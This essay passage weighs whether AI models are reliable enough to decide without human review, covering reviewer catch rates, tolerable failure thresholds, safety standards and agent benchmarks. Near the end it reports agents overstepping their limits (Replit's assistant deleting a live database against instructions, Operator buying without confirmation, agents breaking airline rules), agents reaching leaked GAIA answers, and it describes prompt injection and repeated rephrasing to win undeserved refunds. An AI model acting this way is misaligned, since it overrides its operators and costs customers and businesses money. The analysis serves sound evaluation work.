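This finding may depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But their follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss again. It drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

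In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians using a language model scored lower than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. These scores can't separate c from o, or show how often the physicians ignored the model altogether.

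### What a weak check does to the two thresholds

If people tolerate wrong final decisions at a rate of up to t, a model that decides alone can be wrong at a rate of up to t. If a reviewer catches a share c of the model's errors and wrongly overturns a share o of its correct decisions, the model can be wrong at a rate of up to (t − o) / (1 − c − o).

In the earlier refund example, a clerk who caught four in five errors raised the model's tolerable failure rate from 1% to 5%, assuming she never changed a right answer to a wrong one. If she does that to 0.5% of right answers, the tolerable rate is only 2.6%, and at 1% the model must never be wrong. A clerk who changes no right answers but catches only 30% of errors raises the tolerable rate from 1% to 1.4%. With a weak check, a model must therefore be almost as reliable to advise as to decide, and it can need to be more reliable if the clerk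 introduces enough errors.

A model isn't fit to decide just because it is fit to advise. Patients shouldn't have to accept more harmful replies because their doctors miss most of the errors. If c is about 30% for drafted messages, a model that drafts them needs to be nearly as reliable as one that sends them itself, even though a physician approves every reply and may take the blame for it. The same is true of any use in which reviewers correct few errors, even if it passes as decision support, including under the legal tests of human involvement.

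Both meta-analyses found that people with AI support do better than people without it, and working without it is usually the alternative, so weak reviewers alone are not a good reason to withdraw a tool. This doesn't justify the lenient threshold, which depends on what the reviewer adds to the model. Where the model is stronger than its reviewer, the same data favour letting it decide alone, at least on average. But the average isn't enough to settle the question, because in the Ohio State results the same tool improved nurses' judgement when it was right and reversed it when it was badly wrong.

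### Redesigning the check

Defenders of the first premise can reply that these experiments tested poor checks. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without learning whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.3. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. The evidence is tentative, because the 0.3 estimate is compatible with no gain and none of the experiments varied only feedback. Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, which is difficult when a wrong diagnosis takes years to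 come to light.

The format of the advice matters too. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed 63% to 80% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it listed five possibilities in order, but about 30% when it showed its reasoning. The researchers think a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else. They say step-by-step reasoning helped doctors recognize errors, but the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 gave only an answer. Compared with giving only an answer, showing the reasoning mainly led radiologists to accept more of the right diagnoses, which lowers o more than it raises c.

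A second opinion from other models can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from other families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. However, the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Different models may well have natural errors in common, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

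Training by itself seems to do less, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice. Airlines go further by teaching pilots how each mode of automation can fail and encouraging them to sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. Another option is to stop asking people to check everything. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation.

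Reviewers in all of these experiments caught far fewer errors than a demanding task would require. To bring the refund model's failure rate from 5% to 0.1% by review alone, a clerk would have to catch at least 98% of its errors and change almost no right answers to wrong ones. The physicians in Pakistan, who had the highest catch rate in the table, caught about 60%.

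## What failure rate would be low enough

The argument's second premise is that a system needs a lower failure rate once nobody checks its outputs. How much lower depends on how people set the tolerable rate. They might weigh the cost of errors against the cost of checking, compare the system with the people who do the job now, or fix a rate in advance, as aviation regulators do. For the same system, these methods can produce tolerable rates that differ by several orders of magnitude.

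### Weighing errors against the cost of review

Let L be the average loss from a wrong decision and k the cost of reviewing one case. A model that decides alone loses e × L per case on average. With a reviewer, the loss is the pair's failure rate times L, plus k. On cost alone, the shop should drop the review when:

e × L < (failure rate of the pair) × L + k

The refund model gets 5% of requests wrong on its own and 1.45% with the careful clerk's review. Suppose each review costs $5 in wages and each wrong decision costs $100. Each request then costs the shop an average of $5 without the clerk and $6.45 with her ($1.45 from errors and $5 in wages), even though she prevents more than two-thirds of the errors. Her review saves money only if a wrong decision costs more than about $141.

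Above that figure, the shop would need a better model before it could drop the review. Dividing the inequality by L shows that the model's failure rate must be below 1.45% + $5/L. The limit is 1.95% when an error costs $1,000 and almost exactly 1.45% when it costs $1 million. This thousandfold increase in the cost of an error lowers the limit by only half a percentage point, because the pair's errors also cost more.

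The shop could also have the clerk review the better model. By the formula for the pair, the shop should then drop her review only if e is below (o + k/L) / (c + o), which is usually a slightly stricter threshold.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Limit if the alternative is today's model with the clerk | Limit if the clerk could check the new model too |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6.45% | 6.6% |
| $1,000 | 1.95% | 1.65% |
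| $10,000 | 1.50% | 1.15% |
| $1 million | 1.45% | 1.10% |

Letting a model make million-dollar errors in more than 1% of cases would be reckless. At a failure rate of 1.45%, the shop loses $14,500 per decision on average, with or without the clerk. The rule only determines which of two ways of deciding is better, assuming that someone has to decide. Whether either is acceptable depends on what the decision is worth. If a right decision brings in $50 and a wrong one costs $1 million, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 20,000, whether the model decides alone or with the clerk.

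Like the formula for the pair, the rule gives every error the same weight. If errors that reach customers without the clerk cost $3,000 on average, and the pair's errors cost $1,000, the 1.95% limit falls to 0.65%. Rabanser and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the frequency of an agent's rule violations by their severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

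Errors can also arrive together. A chain that handles 10,000 refund requests a week at a 1.95% failure rate makes an average of 195 wrong decisions a week. It would have the same average if its model made no errors for 49 weeks and then, after a faulty update, got 9,750 requests wrong in the fiftieth. The expected loss is the same, but the bad week might bankrupt the chain. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a bad software update or a power cut that darkens traffic signals could affect hundreds of driverless cars at once, in a way that human drivers are unlikely to experience.

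A clerk who sees the same strange refund twenty times in a morning will probably report it, so her average catch rate understates how useful she is against repeated errors. An automatic limit on total payments might stop them for less than $5 a case.

### Matching the people who do the job now

Comparing the system with people avoids having to put a value on a death or a wrong refusal, but someone still has to choose which people to compare it with. A clerk working alone might get 10% of requests wrong. The refund model gets 5% wrong, which is better than the clerk alone but worse than the two together. If the standard is the unaided clerk, removing the check still lowers the tolerable failure rate, as the second premise claims, but the model meets that lower rate. By the same standard, GPT-4 could have decided alone in the radiology experiment, where it outperformed the radiologists it advised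 but still got one case in five wrong.

British law sets a higher safety standard for driverless vehicles than the average driver meets. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. The government published draft principles in June 2026. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation paper, ranks a careful and competent driver above the average one because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

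The Law Commissions, two law-reform bodies, had earlier asked the public about three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted driverless cars to be safer than people in general, but they agreed on little else. The department now proposes that the cars be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. A draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same words, and the department fears that a stricter British rule would delay the cars and the safety gains it expects from them.

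The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. Under the draft, a car should instead obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and take care around vulnerable people.

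Examiners can test a car's behaviour before it goes on sale, but they can't test its crash rate that early. However, the department simply assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. A car might pass every test and still have rare crashes that no careful person would have. The "careful and competent" standard therefore doesn't set a maximum failure rate for driverless cars.

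Choosing a number would also be difficult because human death rates vary by country and type of road. Koopman and Widen put the human record at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK, so matching the average driver is a 2.6 times stricter standard in the UK. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, a difference as large as the safety margin some people want beyond matching human drivers. In a 2018 study they cite, Liu and colleagues found that a car four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

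An average failure rate also doesn't show who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts that the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved. His requirements for the cars include doing no worse than people on average, not shifting risk onto any identifiable group, and avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver would. A refund model could fail in the same way if it made fewer mistakes than the clerks, but nearly all of them against customers who write poor English.

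### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Where failure means death, even average human performance is a demanding standard. Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) gives a rough estimate for driving. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Vance compared this with text-generation models that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had trained for high reliability. Those models failed about once in 33,000 attempts, or some 300,000 times as often.

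She applied the same method to other jobs and estimated that airline pilots make one fatal error in a billion opportunities. To match the rate at which McDonald's workers insult customers, a language model could insult a customer only once in 2.5 billion conversations, assuming the press reports a tenth of such incidents.

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and the failure rate depends on it. At one decision per mile, the same drivers fail once in 100 million decisions, and at 1,000 they fail once in 100 billion. Vance calls her figures rough but is confident that people would remain many orders of magnitude more reliable under any reasonable count. She compares deaths with bad passages of text, though, which are different kinds of failure. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Vance's post, thinks people are probably worse than neural networks at classifying an image in under a second.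 He thinks people stay alive because they slow down when they see something they don't understand.

Most driving errors are also recoverable, as another commenter, ArthurB, pointed out. Suppose a driver makes one dangerous mistake every mile but usually corrects it herself. If she doesn't, another driver usually brakes, or the road leaves enough room, or the seat belt and airbag save her. If each of these four safeguards works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the result is one death per 100 million miles, the record Vance started from. A driverless car can therefore make more than one mistake in 10 billion decisions, but they must be mistakes that the other safeguards can keep from being fatal.

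Several commenters add that people built their surroundings to suit themselves. Engineers spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving of drivers' mistakes, surgery used to be far deadlier, and a job that people couldn't do reliably would not exist in its present form. This explains why people are reliable, but it doesn't lower the standard a replacement should meet. The commenter JBlack replied that if AI systems can't use the training and procedures that make people reliable, and do worse as a result, they probably shouldn't replace those people.

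The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers. ArthurB wants to compare driverless cars with a rested, attentive driver. Douglas Knight answers that they should be compared with the average of the drivers they replace. Robotaxis replace taxi drivers, who are mostly sober, but they would also replace drunk drivers if cheap rides led drunk people to leave their own cars at home.

Vance's main point holds despite these objections. Most AI benchmarks measure average performance on tasks where 99.9% is close to perfect. A good score on them is weak evidence that an AI is as reliable as human drivers, who kill someone once in 100 million miles.

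### Targets fixed in advance

Some industries set a limit on failures without considering how well people do the job. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Airlines made about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic, by Vance's figures. If the average flight lasted two hours, an industry that exactly met the target would have one catastrophic error about every 12 years. To meet the same target, a system that made 1,000 safety-critical decisions per flight hour could get at most one in a trillion catastrophically wrong.

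IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It measures them on two scales. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the choice depends on how often the plant needs the safety function. An emergency shutdown that the plant needs no more than once a year has a limit on its chance of failing when called on. A function that works more often, or all the time, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, reproduces the standard's figures:

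| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of dangerous failure each time | Needed more often or continuously: hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion |

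The hourly figures describe roughly the same level of safety as the per-use figures, though they look 10,000 times stricter. If a plant needs a shutdown once a year and the shutdown fails one time in 10,000, the plant has one accident in 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours. Applying a number from one scale to the other therefore gives an error of a factor of about 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give SIL 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which on the per-use scale is stricter than the standard's top level.

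According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, engineers find the safety integrity level (SIL) that a rarely used safety function needs by dividing the tolerable accident rate by the rate at which the danger arises. If a reactor overheats once every two years and its owner tolerates one explosion in 1,000 years, the shutdown can fail at most once in 500 overheatings, which falls within SIL 2.

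The same formula applies to a human reviewer if the model's errors are the danger and the reviewer is the shutdown. The careful clerk misses one error in ten, which puts her at the very bottom of SIL 1. The physicians in Pakistan, who missed about 40% of planted errors, don't reach it. This is only an analogy, since the standard covers electronic systems and a clerk who faces 50 errors a week would belong on the hourly scale. But if the target is fixed, the analogy implies that her review contributes one nine, a tenfold reduction in errors.

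A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses can prevent harm by catching its errors, but her wrongful overrides reduce that benefit unless they are harmless. Safety engineers count only dangerous failures, so they exclude a false alarm that shuts a reactor down, which costs money but hurts nobody. The doctor has no equivalent safe option, because overruling a correct diagnosis can harm the patient.

According to itemis, a software company, the SIL numbers apply only to random hardware failures. Nobody can meaningfully put a probability on a mistake in the software or its specification, so the standard requires stricter development and testing methods at each higher level. A developer who promises that a model will meet "one in a billion" is using the number without those methods. Language models don't fit neatly into either category of failure. They can answer the same request differently on two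 attempts, like a part that fails at random, but many of their errors come from training and will recur on similar requests.

Fixed targets can also be far stricter than a requirement to match human performance. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the American rate of one death per 74 million miles is one per 2.5 million hours. That would put American drivers, with their cars and roads, at SIL 2. To meet the aviation target, a driverless car would have to be about 400 times safer than those drivers.

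### What waiting costs

Waiting for an AI system to meet a strict target can also lead to deaths, if the current way of doing things kills people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

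RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven in America after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles within 30 years because buyers trust them sooner, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

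The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that cars improve mainly by driving, so wide use makes them safer sooner than small test fleets could. The second is that the wait lasts 20 years. If developers could reach near-perfection in five years through simulation and supervised testing, an early launch would gain much less, because cars only 10% safer save few lives at first. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

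Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can tell at launch whether cars are 10% safer than human drivers, because deaths are too rare to measure over the first few million miles. RAND's model assumes a level of initial safety, and RAND concedes that no accepted method exists for establishing it. A policy of launching cars when they are 10% safer could in practice allow cars that are less safe. People on the road today would then bear extra risk for the benefit of people on the road later, which Koopman and Widen consider ethically controversial.

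Koopman also objects that cheap driverless travel may put more traffic on the roads. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 12% further, deaths rise slightly. This objection is less damaging, because Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) includes the effect of driverless cars on travel.

Kalra herself does not recommend the 10% threshold. She warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. She thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

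The case for an early launch is weaker for most office software. Running cars without safety drivers provides experience that a small supervised fleet can't, but a refund model handles every request whether it advises or decides, and the clerk's corrections show the developer where it goes wrong. Suppose the shop gets a new model that fails 1% of the time and keeps it as an adviser for a year, over 52,000 requests. By the formula for the pair, the clerk's review would add about 47 wrong decisions, and her time would cost $260,000. Those are real losses, but the errors wouldn't kill anyone, and the review would provide a year of evidence. Waiting does far more harm where no qualified reviewer is available, because people who could have had the machine's decision get none.

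## How reliable current models are

The argument's third premise is that current models, under real conditions, fail far more often than is acceptable for a primary decision maker. Published measurements support this by a wide margin for demanding work, though some kinds of failure are becoming rarer much faster than others.

### Running the same task again

Most tests of AI agents report one accuracy figure from one run of each task. Rabanser and colleagues instead set out to run each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of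 its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the remaining 26.

The researchers then varied the conditions. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

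To measure whether repeated runs end the same way, they use outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, then for that task:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs (p = 0.8) scores 0.36. Two runs of the same task end differently with probability (1 − consistency) / 2, which is 32% for this agent. Its chance of succeeding in all of k independent runs is pᵏ, or 33% for five runs.

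The first version of the paper got this calculation wrong. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains that the old formula overestimated the spread of results and so gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. A task that an agent completed in four of five attempts scored 0 instead of 0.36. The preprint's figures therefore make agents look less consistent than they were, but the correction did not change the main conclusion. The same update blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including websites that host them.

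An agent can score high for consistency by nearly always failing. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, for example, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of the questions right but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as two agents that got 73% and 79% right.

### What improved and what didn't

The best agent on the tracker averages 80.0% accuracy across the two benchmarks. The tracker's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't yet include Claude Opus 4.8, and its results may not hold for later models.

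Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, got 20.5% of the airline tasks right, according to the tracker page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* from Princeton University. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report 60.3% for GPT-5.2 and 79.5% for its successor, GPT-5.5.

These percentages fit three runs of each task, or 78 runs in all, although the paper describes five per task. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if all three end the same way and 1/9 if they split two to one. The average score therefore gives the number of tasks with mixed results, and a similar calculation gives the number of runs that broke a rule.

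| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Average gap between confidence and success rate | 67 points | 27 points | 11 points |
| Chance that a success had higher confidence than a failure | 41% | 57% | 72% |
| Runs that broke a rule | 50 of 78 | 4 of 78 | 5 of 78 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 the failure rate fell by almost half, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 62.8% while outcome consistency barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.60. At 0.60, two runs of the same question end differently about one time in five. (The study lists a second entry for GPT-5.2 at a medium setting, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from different settings.)

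Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved a great deal. GPT-5.2's confidence was off by 27 points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Rabanser and colleagues find the same trend on both benchmarks, and Claude models did particularly well.

Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, shows no such general trend. The researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than chance. It generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker averages only 54% across the two benchmarks. Such an agent can correctly report that it fails one time in five, while its confidence ratings barely help identify which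 cases it got wrong. This matters if those ratings are used to decide which cases a person should see.

Air Canada's chatbot gave no such clue in a case that Rabanser and colleagues describe. It told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said and ordered it to pay damages.

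Agents are robust to obvious technical faults. Most kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data arrived in a new format, though Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent meets in use. Rewording the question caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. It did less damage on the airline tasks, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

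An agent can get a perfect robustness score and still be sensitive to wording. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 requests right as first worded, and 80 right after rewording, but not the same 80. Its average accuracy hasn't changed, so it scores 1.0, yet up to 40 customers got a different result because of how they worded the request. GPT-5.5 scored 1.0 for rewording on the airline tasks, so its average accuracy didn't fall, but individual results may have changed.

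The researchers acknowledge that their study has limits. They used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged whether agents broke rules, and it can be wrong. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The airline percentages also come from only 26 tasks, far too few to show that any agent is 99.9% reliable.

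Benchmark results can show that an agent isn't reliable enough to decide. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999% reliability) in high-stakes autonomous work. GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of the airline tasks, which is 205 to 20,500 times the failure rate that standard allows, or 2.3 to 4.3 nines short. Most refund desks don't need that much reliability. If the shop's requests were as hard as the airline's and it tolerated 1% wrong decisions, the failure rate would be about 20 times too high, or 1.3 nines short.

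### Long tasks

The refund model had a 36% chance of getting twenty requests in a row right, and the same arithmetic applies to the steps within a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. To complete such tasks 99% of the time, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong. If a task is ten times as long, the error rate per step must be about ten times lower to keep the same chance of success.

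A common measure of an AI agent's ability is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails at half of eight-hour tasks. If its chance of going wrong is the same in every minute, the length it can complete 80% of the time is about a third as long, a little over two and a half hours. It could reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about 40 seconds.

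Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, and they can repair some of their mistakes. If the 100-step agent notices and fixes nine in ten of its wrong steps, its effective failure rate falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes 90% of the tasks instead of 37%. The Princeton results suggest that agents can recover when a tool reports an error, because they retry or find another way. A wrong amount in a refund form produces no error message, so the agent has to notice it unprompted. Its weak discrimination suggests it may miss such errors, though rating a finished task isn't the same as checking each step.

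One mistake can also make later ones more likely. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 invented facts, stuck to them when users corrected it, and became hostile in some long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Models have changed a lot since then, but the remedy still works in principle. A shop can break a long job into short ones and check each result before starting the next.

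Hard tasks also tend to take more steps. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions, and their costs became less predictable. Calibration and discrimination both got modestly worse. The extra actions may well be worthwhile, but they also give an agent more chances to make mistakes on questions where its confidence is a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

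### Diagnosis with little information

In a large test of medical reasoning, language models did worst when they did not yet have all the facts, which is when doctors usually have to act. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases, following the steps a doctor would take in each. A model first listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and first findings (the differential diagnosis), then chose tests, named a final diagnosis and planned treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis, but their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

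Accounts of the models' accuracy in final diagnosis differ. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, states that every model was correct more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Iraola Iribarren's news report, *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, gives a range from around 60% to over 90%, depending on the model. The difference is large for an unsupervised system, since a 40% failure rate is at least four times the rate the hospital group describes.

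The bad result sounds worse than it is because the study defines failure strictly. Models had to select every answer that applied to each question, and they failed if they missed one correct answer or included one wrong one. Their average accuracy, the study's other measure, was between 81% and 90% overall, and only moderately lower for differential diagnosis than for the other stages. Both figures can be true only if average accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers. If a model has an 85% chance of judging each of ten possible conditions correctly, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only about 20% of the time.

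A doctor can use a list of possible conditions that is mostly right, since she can add what is missing and ignore what doesn't fit. If a system orders the tests itself, the patient may never be tested for a condition it left out. The failure rate doesn't measure this danger, because it counts a missed heart attack and a harmless extra suggestion equally.

The study was lenient in one respect. Iraola Iribarren explains that the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed at the differential diagnosis. In a clinic, a doctor who hasn't thought of a condition may not order the test that would reveal it, and the final diagnosis then rests on incomplete evidence. A high score on the final diagnosis therefore doesn't show that a model could have reached it by itself.

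The test was harsh in other respects, and it is already dated. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in the second half of 2025. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, disabled web search and gave the models no medical guidelines or calculators. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, and models designed for reasoning did better than the rest. The researchers say that weakness in differential diagnosis persisted across generations, but their results are weak evidence about what a 2026 model can do with its reasoning turned on. On the other hand, the cases are publicly available, so some models may have seen them in training.

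Rao and colleagues conclude that models should work under a clinician's supervision and on tasks with little uncertainty. No doctors took the test, so the study can't show that the models are worse than doctors. It does support part of the argument for a stricter threshold, because a model that does well on complete cases can do much worse at earlier stages, when information is missing. Some cases were also hard for models from every developer, which limits how much it helps to have one model check another.

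### Exceeding instructions

An agent can also fail by doing something nobody authorized. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user.

The airline tasks include four kinds of rules that test for this. An agent must not change bookings without permission, must charge and refund the correct amounts, must verify the customer's identity, and must not let a customer talk it out of the airline's policy. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These errors are usually mistakes in arithmetic or in applying the fare rules, but a combined violation rate counts them together with cases where the agent exceeded its authority,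 such as canceling a booking without being asked.

Models follow rules much more reliably than they did in 2024. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of its 78 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in five, which is still 6.4%. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in only four runs, although it failed nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5. These counts are too small to rank the two models on compliance, but they show that an agent can get much better at its task without breaking fewer rules.

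Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where medium counts as 0.5 and high as 1, so at least one of the five must have been rated high. An airline that handles 10,000 calls a week can't treat high-severity violations as rare. At the same rate, about 640 calls a week would involve a violation, and more than 100 might involve a high-severity one.

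The researchers argue that their tests could have revealed the weaknesses in the Replit and Operator agents before release. This is plausible, but they are judging after the fact and didn't run the tests on those products. Finding a violation that happens once in 10,000 runs would also take many runs.

Operators can enforce some rules without depending on the model. For example, payment software can block any refund over $500 that an agent attempts without a supervisor's approval, and an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it. Such limits work best for rules that a program can check, such as limits on amounts or types of action. They help less with a rule such as "don't make exceptions for customers who threaten to complain".

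### Deliberate attacks

An average failure rate covers whatever requests come in, but a dishonest customer looks for one that the model handles badly. Suppose each attempt at an undeserved refund has a 1% chance of success. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If a better model cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the customer needs 1,000 attempts to have the same chance, and a program could easily write that many messages. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt could be no higher than 1 in 10,000.

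Attempts are rarely independent, however. If the model has no weakness of the kind the customer is looking for, all 100 will fail. Once a message works, it will probably work again, and the customer can post it online. If 200 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests used a message that always succeeded, and the model still got 5% of the other 800 wrong, its failure rate would rise from 5% to 24% in a week. The shop would not have foreseen this rise by testing the model on last month's requests.

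The Princeton tests don't include attacks of this kind, but their results on rewording suggest why such attacks are a concern. Some agents lose a good part of their accuracy on GAIA when questions are rephrased, even without any intent to mislead. A customer needs only one phrasing to succeed, so if the model correctly refuses him under nine wordings in ten, he has a 65% chance of getting the money in ten independent tries.

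The attacker may also be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the person it works for. An agent that sees only a company's own records is less exposed than one that browses the web or reads incoming email. Rabanser and colleagues also list malicious tools, poisoned data and social engineering as threats that future tests should cover. They note that attackers can get in through an agent's tools, its memory and its long exchanges with users, and they consider it unresolved which attacks to test for.

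GPT-4o checked whether the airline agents gave in to emotional appeals, false claims of authority or threats. These attacks are mild because the simulation doesn't keep trying different approaches until one works. An agent that pays money to strangers will therefore probably fail more often than these tests suggest, and its average score doesn't show how much more often.

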